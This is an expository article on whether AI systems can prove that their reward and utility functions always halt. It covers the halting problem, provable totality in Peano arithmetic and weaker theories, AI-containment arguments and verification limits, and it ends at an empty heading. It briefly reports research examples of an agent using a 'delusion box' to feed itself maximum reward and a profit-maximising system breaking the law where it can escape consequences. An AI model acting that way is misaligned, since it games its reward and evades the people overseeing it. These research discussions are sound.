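# Can an AI system prove that its own reward and utility functions always halt?

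## Total functions, and what it means to prove totality from within

A program is total if it returns a value on every permitted input, and partial if it runs forever on even one of them. The distinction comes from computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic that grew out of work by Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s. It matters for artificial agents because many designs choose an action by running a program that computes scores, and the agent can't act if that program never returns one. A designer would like to prove in advance that the program always halts. Mathematical logic limits which proofs of this kind exist, and the limits depend a good deal on who is proving what, and from which axioms.

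### Reward and utility functions as programs

A reward function scores a state or an action. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a checkmate and 0 for any other move. A utility function scores an outcome, or a whole history of what an agent did and saw. Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that utility functions can express any preferences that are complete (they compare every pair of outcomes) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

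Reward and utility functions overlap. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, uses a utility function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every finite history of actions and observations. An agent that learns from rewards is a special case in which each observation contains a reward and the utility of a history is its latest reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and replace the sum with a more general function of the history.

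To see how a partial function stalls an agent, take the basic design in Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*. The agent computes the value v of a history h by recursion:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over actions a of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over observations o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here u is the utility function, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o after history h and action a. The recursion stops at a fixed last time step, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. With four possible actions, four possible observations and ten steps to go, the agent calls u on 16¹⁰ histories, about 1.1 trillion, at the last step alone. If any call to u never returns, the agent can't compute the maximum that depends on it, so it can't finish the comparisons needed to choose its first action. This is true even if the history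 is improbable or another action is obviously better.

Hardly anyone writes such a function on purpose, but a search or subroutine inside a function can fail to halt. One example in Hibbard's 2011 paper is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to learn its own model of the world and then find John Smith in it. If nothing in the model matches, a carelessly written search runs forever. Hibbard's proof that the utility function is finitely computable therefore assumes that the model is of a finite kind, that the agent can compute it (perhaps approximately) from its history, and that the matching algorithm "always halts", if necessary by reporting that it found no match. Under these assumptions, the utility is a finite sum. A reward function that grades code by running it has the same weakness, since it returns nothing when the code loops forever.

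### Halting on every input

A program S that adds up a finite list of whole-number scores always halts, because its loop runs once per entry and the length of the list is fixed before the loop starts. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed in this way. A programming language that offers no other loops is an example of a total language, one whose rules allow only programs that halt.

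Program C starts from a positive whole number n. If n is even, C halves it; otherwise C triples it and adds one. It repeats this until it reaches 1, then returns a score based on the number of steps. Starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which takes eight steps, while starting from 27 takes 111. The claim that C is total is equivalent to the Collatz conjecture. Vasilyev (2026) still states it as a conjecture in *Up or down by half*, and Angeltveit (2026) writes in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture* that a proof "appears to be out of reach with current techniques".

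C is a candidate for totality only because its permitted inputs are the positive whole numbers. On input 0, it would halve zero forever, and on −1 it would alternate forever between −2 and −1.

In symbols, with e standing for a program:

Tot(e) = ∀x ∃s Halt(e, x, s)

This means that for every input x there is a number s such that program e halts on x within s steps. Halt(e, x, s) is easy to decide, because a machine can run e on x for s steps and check whether it has halted. The order of the quantifiers matters because it lets s depend on x, as it does for S, which needs more steps for longer lists. Reversing the order to "there is an s such that for every x" would give the much stronger claim that one time limit works for all inputs.

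The step counter is useful even with partial programs. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) uses a partial function f that takes arbitrarily large values, and requires a total function that finds, for any bound, an input on which f exceeds that bound. Trying the inputs one after another could get stuck on the first one where f loops. But if f halts on an input, it does so after some finite number of steps, so one can search through pairs of an input and a step count instead, and checking each pair always finishes.

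Testing does not settle whether a "for all, there exists" statement is true or false. A finished run shows that the program halts on one input, but infinitely many others remain. Computers have confirmed that C halts for every n below 2⁷¹, and Angeltveit expects a better algorithm to reach 2⁷⁷ with similar resources, but both ranges are finite. An unfinished run shows even less, because the program might stop at the next step. If the Collatz conjecture is false, some sequence either enters another cycle, which a repeated number would reveal, or grows without limit, which no amount of running would reveal. *An Extension of the Collatz Conjecture modulo 2^p+2^q* (2026) describes a naive test for a family of related rules in which a counterexample within the tested range would keep the testing loop from terminating, so the test could never report it.

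There are still reasonable grounds to believe that C is total. In the standard heuristic, which Vasilyev describes, going from one odd number in the sequence to the next multiplies by 3 and removes two factors of 2 on average, so the number loses about 0.415 binary digits each time. Riho Terras and C. J. Everett proved that for almost every starting number, the sequence falls below that number. Neither argument proves Tot(C), since "almost every" allows exceptions and a single exception would make C partial.

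### Theories, certificates and checkers

A proof could establish Tot(e). A theory T is a set of axioms whose proofs a machine can check. Here T stands for the system's own reasoning. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and full induction, which says that if a statement holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. The fragment IΣ1 limits induction to statements of the form "there is a number such that" followed by a decidable condition, such as "there is a number s such that e halts on x within s steps."

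A proof is a finite list of statements, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a rule of logic. The proof that S is total goes roughly like this. On any list, S reaches a point where it has added none of the entries, and if it reaches a point where it has added the first k, one more round adds the next. By induction, S reaches the end of the list. Written out in full, this argument is a certificate, which is a concrete, checkable proof that one particular program is total. A checker is the program that accepts or rejects certificates, for instance by going through the proof line by line. A program e is provably total in T when T proves Tot(e). The induction above can be written as a proof in PA, so S is provably total in PA.

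Certificates can be too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof ran to 17 million lines, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that several Lean checkers had accepted every step. However, such acceptance covers only the formal statement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem with the accompanying Lean proof and found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thought the Lean code probably did contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. Similarly, a certificate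 of Tot(e) applies only to the exact program e, so an engineer who deploys a slightly different program has no certificate for it.

A certificate is only as reliable as the theory T it relies on. T is consistent, written Con(T), if it proves no contradiction. PA with the added axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent, so it proves every statement, including that a program that always loops forever is total.

Consistency alone is not enough, because a consistent theory can prove that a program halts when it doesn't. The stronger property of 1-consistency requires that whenever T proves that some search succeeds, it does succeed. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" lacks this property. If PA is consistent, then so is this theory, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but the theory proves that a search through all the proofs of PA will find a contradiction, when in fact the search goes on forever.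 A checker for this theory would accept a certificate for a program that ignores its input and runs this search, although the program never halts.

If T is 1-consistent, it cannot prove Tot(e) when e is not total. Suppose T proves Tot(e). Then for any particular input, say 7, T also proves that e halts on 7 after some number of steps. This means that a search through s = 0, 1, 2 and so on eventually succeeds, and a 1-consistent theory proves only true statements of this kind, so e does halt on 7. The same argument works for every other input, so e is total.

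The last example program, G, is defined using a theory T. Proofs are finite texts, so one can encode them as numbers. On input n, G loops forever if n encodes a proof of a contradiction in T, and otherwise returns 0. If T is consistent, G returns 0 on every input, and if T is inconsistent, G loops on some input. Tot(G) is therefore true exactly when Con(T) is, which is why T cannot prove Tot(G) if T is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic.

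### From within, and three different questions

A proof of totality from within uses only the axioms of T, the theory that the system itself reasons with. Anyone who accepts Con(T) as an extra axiom can prove in a few lines that G is total, but that proof belongs to a stronger theory, and a checker for T would reject the line that introduces Con(T). A proof written by a person or another program still counts as a proof from within if T's checker accepts it. This account is somewhat idealised, because a trained neural network does not come with a list of axioms. T describes such a system only to the extent that the system acts on what a particular checker has accepted.

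People who ask whether a system can prove that its own functions halt may have any of three questions in mind:

- Does T prove Tot(e) for one given program e? That varies with the program. For S the answer is yes, for G it is no if T is consistent, and for C nobody knows.
- Is there a procedure that takes any program whatever and decides correctly whether it is total? There is none, and stronger axioms do not help.
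- Does T prove that every program for which its checker accepts a certificate is total? It does not if it is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, though a stronger theory may prove this about T.

The last of these requires a reflection principle, a statement of the form "if T proves A, then A", for one sentence or a class of them. For example, "if T proves Tot(C), then C is total" is the instance for the sentence Tot(C). To justify trusting the checker on every program, T would need the principle for all sentences Tot(e) at once.

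Confusing these questions leads to bad inferences in both directions. No procedure can sort all programs into total and partial, but this does not rule out certifying S. Nor does accepting many certificates prove, inside T, that the next one will also be sound.

### What totality does not settle

To make a single decision, an agent needs its reward or utility function to halt only on the histories it considers. This is a weaker property than totality, and a finished run on each history demonstrates it. Designers ask for a function that halts on every possible history because nobody can list in advance the ones the agent will consider.

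A total program may still need longer than the age of the universe to halt, and, as Hibbard remarks in the paper on self-modeling agents, "the environment will not wait". He also suggests that agents can avoid PA and its logical problems, because our universe holds at most about 10¹²⁰ bits and halting is decidable for programs with finite memory. Indeed, a deterministic program that takes no further input and returns to an earlier memory state will repeat itself forever, so one can run it until it halts or repeats a state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits, so exhaustive checking is infeasible in general and short proofs are still useful. Hibbard regards limited memory and speed as a more serious problem than the logical ones. The practical remedy for slowness is to limit the number of steps and return a default value when the limit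 is reached. This makes any program total, but the answer may be wrong.

A total function can also return the wrong value. A program meant to sum lists is total if it returns 0 for every list, but it is incorrect. Even a correct utility function can leave an agent unable to decide. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment compatible with its data, with a computable lower bound on those probabilities. If the agent's computable utility function is unbounded, its expected utilities do not converge, even though each outcome has a well-defined utility. Wyeth and Hutter give an example without uncertainty. An agent receives 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at time t, and nothing if it never presses it. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one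 more step always earns more, so no best policy exists.

Scoring other programs adds a further difficulty, even if they are all total. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) calls a policy total computable if it returns its next action at every finite history. For any program e, the paper constructs a policy that simulates e for t steps at turn t, reveals a hidden bit once it has seen e halt, and otherwise waits. This policy is total whether or not e halts. But if an objective ranks revealing the bit at startup above waiting forever and meets the paper's monotonicity condition, no single algorithm can compute it for all total policies.

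Finally, a function may halt promptly, compute exactly what its author wrote, and still express the wrong preferences. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard imagines a chief executive who tells a powerful system to maximise profits. A program can compute profit without any risk of looping, but the system will break the law wherever it calculates that it can escape the consequences. The 2011 paper discusses Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent whose utility is the latest reward it observes has a motive to use the box to feed itself the maximum reward, even though the function that reads that reward is a very simple total program.

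## Why no procedure decides totality for every program

A procedure that decides totality would take the text of any program, always halt, and correctly answer whether that program is total. A problem is decidable if such a procedure exists for it and undecidable otherwise. Totality is undecidable. The quickest proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a program p halts on a single input x.

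### The halting problem

Suppose that a program H always halts and correctly answers whether any program p halts on any input x. Then someone could write a program q that takes the text of a program p and works as follows:

1. q runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is yes, q loops forever.
3. If the answer is no, q halts.

If q halts when run on its own text, H must have returned "doesn't halt", and if q loops forever, H must have returned "halts". Either way H is wrong about q, so H cannot exist.

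A procedure that decides totality could also decide halting. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, we would write a new program that ignores its own input and runs p on x. The new program halts on every input if p halts on x, and on none otherwise, so checking whether it is total would tell us whether p halts on x. No procedure can decide that for every p and x, so no procedure can decide totality for every program.

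Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that neither the halting problem nor this proof appears in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the result. Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book. Turing's machines ran forever, printing the digits of a real number, and he proved that no procedure decides which machines are "circle-free", that is, print infinitely many digits. Hamkins and Nenu note that this problem is strictly harder than the halting problem. It is equivalent to deciding totality. Given a machine, we can write a program that on input n runs the machine until it has printed n digits. The program is total exactly when the machine is circle-free. Conversely, given a program e, we can build a machine that runs e on 0, prints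 a digit, runs e on 1, prints another digit, and so on. This machine is circle-free exactly when e is total. The undecidability of totality is therefore, in substance, the older result.

### The list argument

A program can list all the pairs (p, x) for which p halts on x. It runs every program on every input in rounds, giving each pair more steps in each round, and prints a pair when the run halts. No program can list exactly the total programs.

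Suppose that p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on is a computable list of total programs, which means that some program returns the text of pₙ for any n. Define a new program d by

d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1

If p₀ always returns 0, p₁ returns its input and p₂ returns the square of its input, then d returns 1 on input 0, 2 on input 1 and 5 on input 2. The program d is total, because fetching pₙ takes finitely many steps and pₙ halts on n. But d differs from every pₖ on input k, so d is missing from the list, as is every other program that computes the same function. Adding d to the front of the list doesn't help, because the same construction produces another total program that the longer list omits.

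The argument applies whether the list comes from the programs of a total language or from the programs that a theory T proves total, but every program on the list must be total. A list of all programs is easy to produce, and it includes d, say as p₇₀₀. If d halted on 700, d(700) would equal d(700) + 1, which is impossible, so d never halts on 700.

No program can list the partial programs either. Given a program p and an input x, we can build a program that ignores its own input and runs p on x. This new program is partial exactly when p never halts on x, so if we could list the partial programs, we could also list the pairs (p, x) for which p never halts on x. We can already list the pairs for which p halts. Since every pair is on one of these two lists, we could solve the halting problem, which is undecidable, by generating both lists in parallel until the given pair appeared.

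### How much harder than halting

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by the quantifiers needed to state them. "There is a number of steps after which p halts on x" has one quantifier in front of a decidable condition. Tot(e), "for every input x there is a number of steps s after which program e halts on x", has two, which puts it at the level called Π₂.

Totality is also complete for that level, meaning that every other problem there translates into a question about totality. Any claim of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is decidable, has a corresponding program that on input x tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until R(x, y) holds. The claim is true exactly when this program is total.

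Two famous conjectures show the difference between halting and totality. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Charlesworth (2014) explains in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* that this is a halting question, since a program that searches for a counterexample halts only if the conjecture is false. That approach fails for the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because no single number would refute it. But the twin prime conjecture is a totality question: a program that takes x and searches for a twin prime pair above x halts for every x exactly when the conjecture is true.

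Even a machine that could look up the answer to every halting question could not decide totality. It could identify a program that isn't total by checking inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found one on which the program never halts. On a total program this search would never end, and a standard theorem about the arithmetical hierarchy shows that no other method can decide totality for every program.

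By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no procedure can decide any other property of the function a program computes either, unless all programs have the property or none do. To prove it, assume that a program that never halts lacks the property, and pick a program r that has it. (If a program that never halts has the property, pick an r that lacks it, and the same argument works.) Given a program p and an input x, write a new program that on input y first runs p on x and then runs r on y. If p halts on x, the new program computes the same function as r, so it has the property. If p doesn't halt on x, the new program never halts, so it lacks the property. A procedure that decides the property would therefore also decide halting, which is impossible.

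By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every reward function whether it ever returns a score above 1. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of a program having at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them.

### From undecidability to limits on AI

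Several authors have used these theorems to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently general AI system. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. No procedure decides, for every program and input, whether the program halts.
2. Therefore no procedure decides, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
3. A sufficiently general AI system can run any program.
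4. Therefore no procedure decides, for every input, whether such a system will do harm.
5. Therefore nobody can guarantee that a particular system of this kind is safe.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) describe a program called HaltHarm, which runs a given program on a given input in isolation and then carries out an action that harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the program it runs halts, so a procedure that detected harm in all cases would solve the halting problem. They also assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every program and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem, which is to block such a machine whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise.

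The theorem about harm is correct, and the problem can be undecidable even for a single fixed system. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the halting problem for one universal machine, which runs any program it receives, is as hard as the general halting problem. If an AI system runs any program it receives, without limits, no procedure can sort its inputs into safe and harmful ones.

The last step does not follow. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion, because engineers study particular programs and Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary ones. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure proves or refutes every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and people have proved that a whole operating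 system correctly implements its specification. The response adds that designers can build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This seems too optimistic about what people can verify. The Collatz program C is a few lines long and wasn't designed to resist analysis, yet nobody can prove that it is total. CSER does concede that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and that this is a serious source of risk.

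It can be easy to prove whether a reward function is total even if it runs arbitrary programs. A reward function that runs every program it receives without a limit is partial, because it never returns when given a program that loops forever. Stopping each program after a million steps and returning 0 would make the function total. Both proofs are short, even though no procedure can decide, for every program the function might receive, whether that program would halt on its own.

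### Systems that may answer "don't know"

Alfonseca and colleagues write that anyone judging whether a machine is harmful must, at best, accept a small but positive error rate. This limit applies to methods that must give a verdict on every program. A checker that accepts only programs with valid certificates in a 1-consistent theory never wrongly calls a program total, but it leaves some programs without a verdict.

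Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a limit on systems that are free to abstain. They presented a revised version at the conference FORC as *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), replacing the word "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". They define the three terms as follows:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may also answer "don't know".
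- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to some instance of a task, the system solves that instance with a probability above zero.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. One of the tasks they consider is deciding whether a program is total. In the simplest case, the system A always halts and uses no randomness. They construct a program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if the output is "total", and otherwise returns 0. If A is accurate, it can't output "total", because the program would then loop. So the program returns 0 and is total. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is total, but A never gives that answer.

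The general version drops the assumption that A always halts and uses the list argument again, with traces in place of the list. A trace is a complete record of a run of A. A new program takes a pair consisting of a program P and a trace. If the trace shows A approving P as total, the new program runs P on that same pair and puts "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise it returns 0. The new program therefore differs from each approved program on the input that contains the approval. If A approved the new program itself, the program would have to call itself forever on that input. Panigrahy and Sharan state that no A can approve it, but this holds only if A is accurate, since a system that approves everything would wrongly approve this program too.

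The theorem is less damaging to machines than its wording suggests, because the human proof assumes that A is accurate, and A may not have that premise. The program G works in the same way, with Con(T) as the extra premise. If A is inaccurate, the people who trust it may "prove" that a looping program halts. Giving A the premise produces a new system, which Panigrahy and Sharan note has its own unsolvable program. They do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they distinguish their result from the arguments of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can do what no machine can. A standard objection to those arguments is that humans can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

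Charlesworth makes a related criticism of earlier attempts to apply Gödel's and Turing's results to agents, which assumed that the agents never err. His theorem does not assume this. Roughly, if an agent can correctly deduce certain facts about how well a piece of software solves halting problems, it can also correctly deduce that the software lacks the agent's own ability to solve them. An agent therefore cannot correctly deduce all those facts about itself, because it would then lack its own ability.

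Allowing probabilistic answers does not remove the limit. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" with probability above zero, the program's real chance of halting is within 0.25 of that probability. They construct a program that runs the system many times on the program's own code and estimates how often the output is "halts". The program then loops forever if the estimate is more than half and halts if it is less. A calibrated system that always halts must abstain on this program every time, although the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

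All these results are about worst cases, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. The programs in their proofs all call the system that is checking them. S adds up a list of scores and makes no such call. A reward function that called its own certifier would be more exposed to the problem these proofs describe.

### Programs designed for verification

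No procedure works for all programs, but a particular program may still be verifiable. The undecidability proofs start with a procedure and then construct a program that defeats it. A designer can instead choose a proof method first and then write a program that suits it. The simple loop in S, for example, suits a proof by induction.

The designer's choice of program to compute a given function also matters. Let S′ be a program that first runs C on the length of the list plus one, discards the result, and then adds up the entries. If the Collatz conjecture is true, S and S′ return the same value on every list. Yet S has a short certificate, and nobody can write one for S′. An engineer who meets a program like S′ can delete the useless step instead of trying to prove the Collatz conjecture.

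Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They grant that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence can't be restricted this way because it will need a Turing-complete language (one that can express every computable function) to work on problems like epidemics and poverty. But a Turing-complete language also contains programs that are easy to verify, and writing S in one makes it no harder to verify. Even if a whole agent is too complicated to verify, its reward function may be simple enough.

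Their example of hard cases is also weaker now. A busy beaver is a machine that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape before halting, among machines with the same number of states. In 2021 they reported that researchers believed about 40 five-state machines ran forever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled whether each remaining five-state machine halts, with a proof that the proof checker Coq accepted. No single method can do this for machines of every size, but people can still settle particular cases, sometimes with a great deal of work.

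Gumbau Mezquita makes a more ambitious impossibility argument. He shows that for every verifier that observes a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs, there is a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on the others. This is a sound objection to testing. He also claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time works this way, which is false, because a proof checker can read the program's text. The certificate for S, for example, is finite but covers infinitely many lists.

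He also extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite their own code. Under certain conditions on the rewriting rule, no procedure can decide for every program whether the rewrite adds or removes a property such as totality. He infers that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to have the property will keep it. His own example contradicts this. Its rule turns each program into one that can halt only on input 0, so the rewritten program is never total. A program known to be total will therefore always lose totality. The example is undecidable only because no procedure can decide for every program whether the original was total.

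### The finite-memory objection

In principle, these theorems don't apply to real computers, because real computers have finite memory. A deterministic machine with b bits of memory and no further input has at most 2ᵇ memory states, and if it returns to an earlier one, it never halts. It therefore halts within 2ᵇ steps or not at all, so running it for that many steps shows whether it halts.

Every extra bit of memory doubles the bound. At a billion steps per second, the count for 64 bits could take about 585 years. The method also requires a counter and a copy of the machine's memory, so a computer cannot use it to check the whole of itself.

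A cleverer method may do much better on many programs, but Panigrahy and Sharan show that none does so on all of them. For any time limit t, they construct a program that runs an accurate checker to determine whether the program itself will fail to halt within t steps. If the checker outputs that the program will not halt in time, the program halts immediately, and otherwise it loops. That output would be wrong if it came much before step t, so the checker must either abstain or take almost t steps, about as long as running the program. Someone who assumes the checker is accurate can again prove in a few lines that the program does not halt within t steps.

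The problem becomes undecidable again if one procedure must cover finite machines of every size. Gumbau Mezquita relies here on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about first-order sentences, which can refer to all the objects in a structure but not to all sets of them. For any machine, one can write a first-order sentence that describes a complete run as a grid of times and memory cells, with the right starting position, the right transitions and a halting state. A finite structure that satisfies this sentence is a record of a halting run, so one exists exactly when the machine halts. Therefore, no procedure can decide which first-order sentences are true in all finite structures, and no program can even list them all.

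Gumbau Mezquita concludes that exhaustive search can check a safety property on a single finite configuration, but that no algorithm can certify the property across all possible finite hardware. He uses this to argue against a proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI only from machines that halt. He adds that even checking one configuration can be intractable in the worst case.

However, Trakhtenbrot's theorem also concerns a procedure for all sentences, and particular sentences can still have proofs that cover every finite size. The induction for S is such a proof, since it covers lists of every length without examining any of them. Any deployed machine has a fixed memory size, so the obstacle there is the amount of computation the search needs. A short proof avoids that search, whether or not the memory is finite.

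## Which programs a formal theory can prove total

A theory T can often prove that a given program is total, and T can be quite weak. For example, IΣ1, which is weaker than PA, can prove that S, the program that adds up a finite list of scores, is total. The proof is by induction on k, using the statement "there is a number of steps after which S has added exactly the first k entries". IΣ1 allows this induction because the statement consists of "there is a number such that" followed by a condition that a machine can check.

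The same proof works for any loop whose number of rounds is fixed before it starts, including nested loops, as long as the steps inside always halt. Hibbard's basic agent values a history with a recursion of this kind, which stops at a fixed last time step. IΣ1 can therefore prove that the recursion is total if it can prove that the utility function u and the probability function ρ are total.

### A total program that T cannot certify

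Applying the list argument to the programs that T proves total gives a program that T cannot prove total. From here on, d stands for this program. On input n, it works as follows:

1. d checks whether n encodes a proof in T of Tot(e) for some program e.
2. If it does, d runs e on n and returns the result plus one.
3. If it doesn't, d returns 0.

If T is 1-consistent, d is total. The check always finishes, and d only runs a program e when T proves Tot(e), which a 1-consistent theory does only if e really is total. (The converse also holds, so d is total exactly when T is 1-consistent.)

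Suppose that T proved Tot(d), and let n encode the proof. On input n, d would find the proof and run d on n again, and so on forever. So d would not be total, which is impossible if T is 1-consistent. Even if T is only consistent, it cannot prove Tot(d), because it could also prove that d loops on n and would then be inconsistent.

Rewriting d as a different program does not help, because no program that T proves total computes the same function as d. If n encodes a proof of Tot(e), then d(n) = e(n) + 1, so d and e differ on input n. Someone who trusts T could add Tot(d) to it as an axiom, but the stronger theory would have its own version of d that it could not prove total.

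### How far IΣ1 and PA reach

For several theories, logicians have worked out exactly which functions the theory can prove total. Ono and Kadota (1986), in *Provably recursive functions in fragments of Peano arithmetic*, call a function provably recursive in a theory if the theory proves that at least one program for it is total. The more induction a theory allows, the faster these functions can grow.

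The connection is clear in a theory weaker than IΣ1 that limits induction to statements in which every quantifier has an upper bound, as in "there is a y below x² such that". *First-Order Proof Theory of Arithmetic* (Buss, 1998) presents Rohit Parikh's 1971 theorem that if this theory proves a function total, then some polynomial bounds the function's values. Since 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial, the theory cannot prove that any program for 2ⁿ is total.

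The functions that IΣ1 can prove total are exactly the primitive recursive functions, which include 2ⁿ and functions that grow much faster. Logicians use the fast-growing hierarchy to describe which functions PA can prove total. *Provably Computable Functions and the Fast Growing Hierarchy* (Buchholz and Wainer, 1987) uses a version in which F₀(n) is n + 1 and each later function applies the one before it n + 1 times, starting from n.

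| Function | Formula | Value at 1 | Value at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₀ | n + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| F₁ | 2n + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| F₂ | 2ⁿ⁺¹(n + 1) − 1 | 7 | 23 |
| F₃ | F₂ applied n + 1 times | 2,047 | a number with about 121 million digits |

Every primitive recursive function eventually stays below one of the functions F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. The function F_ω(n) = Fₙ₊₁(n) uses the next function in this sequence each time n increases by one, so it eventually exceeds every primitive recursive function and is not primitive recursive itself.

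The label ω is an ordinal. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and later ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond all such towers is ε0. The hierarchy continues along these ordinals. For input n, the function F_(ω+1) applies F_ω repeatedly, n + 1 times in total. An ordinal such as ω² has no immediate predecessor, so the definition fixes a sequence of smaller ordinals that approach it, and the input n determines which of them is used.

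Buchholz and Wainer prove that PA can prove a function total exactly when the function belongs to the hierarchy below ε0, meaning that for some fixed ordinal α below ε0, a program computes it within F_α(n) steps for all but finitely many inputs n. The bound must apply to the running time and not just the values, since a function that returns only 0 or 1 may still take extremely long to compute.

Ono and Kadota give the corresponding result for weaker theories. Induction on statements with one quantifier reaches the levels below ω, which contain the primitive recursive functions. Two quantifiers reach the levels below ω^ω, and three reach those below ω^(ω^ω). PA allows induction on statements with any number of quantifiers, so it reaches every level below ε0.

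To prove that F_α is total, Buchholz and Wainer use induction along the ordinals up to α, which is valid because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. PA can justify this induction for each particular α below ε0, but taller towers of exponents require induction on more complicated statements. To show that PA can prove totality only up to this limit, they turn a proof in PA into an infinite proof that replaces induction with a separate case for every number, then eliminate nearly all the intermediate lemmas. An ordinal below ε0 measures the size of the resulting proof and gives a bound on how long a search for the function's value can take.

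### The Ackermann and Goodstein functions

The Ackermann function is just out of reach of IΣ1. One version has these rules:

A(0, y) = y + 1

A(x + 1, 0) = A(x, 1)

A(x + 1, y + 1) = A(x, A(x + 1, y))

A(1, y) is y + 2, A(2, y) is 2y + 3, and A(3, y) is 2^(y+3) − 3. A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits.

To prove that the program always halts, suppose that for some x it computes A(x, y) for every y. Then it also computes A(x + 1, 0), which equals A(x, 1). If it computes A(x + 1, y), it also computes A(x + 1, y + 1) by applying A(x, ·) to the result. By induction on y, it computes A(x + 1, y) for every y, and a second induction, on x, covers every x. The second induction is on the statement "for every y there is a number of steps after which the program halts on x and y", which has one quantifier more than IΣ1 allows in an induction. No other proof in IΣ1 exists either, because A(n, n) eventually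 exceeds every primitive recursive function. PA allows the second induction, so it can prove that the program always halts.

Goodstein sequences give a function that PA cannot prove total. To start one from 4, we write 4 in base 2 as 2², replace each 2 with a 3, and subtract 1, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In base 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. Replacing each base 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41, and the next two terms are 60 and 83. An exponent at least as large as the base must also be written in that base. The sequence ends if it reaches 0.

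Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. The proof replaces the base with ω at every stage, which turns the sequence 4, 26, 41, 60 into ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2. Changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the process must stop. Starting from 3 takes 5 steps, but starting from 4 takes 3·2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, which is two fewer than F₃(2).

Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Buchholz and Wainer give a shorter proof, due to Cichon, based on the hierarchy. As the starting number increases, the sequences need ordinals arbitrarily close to ε0, so the number of steps to reach 0 grows faster than any function that PA certifies. A program that counts the steps is total, but PA has no certificate for it or for any other program that computes the same function.

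### Proofs for each input and one proof for all inputs

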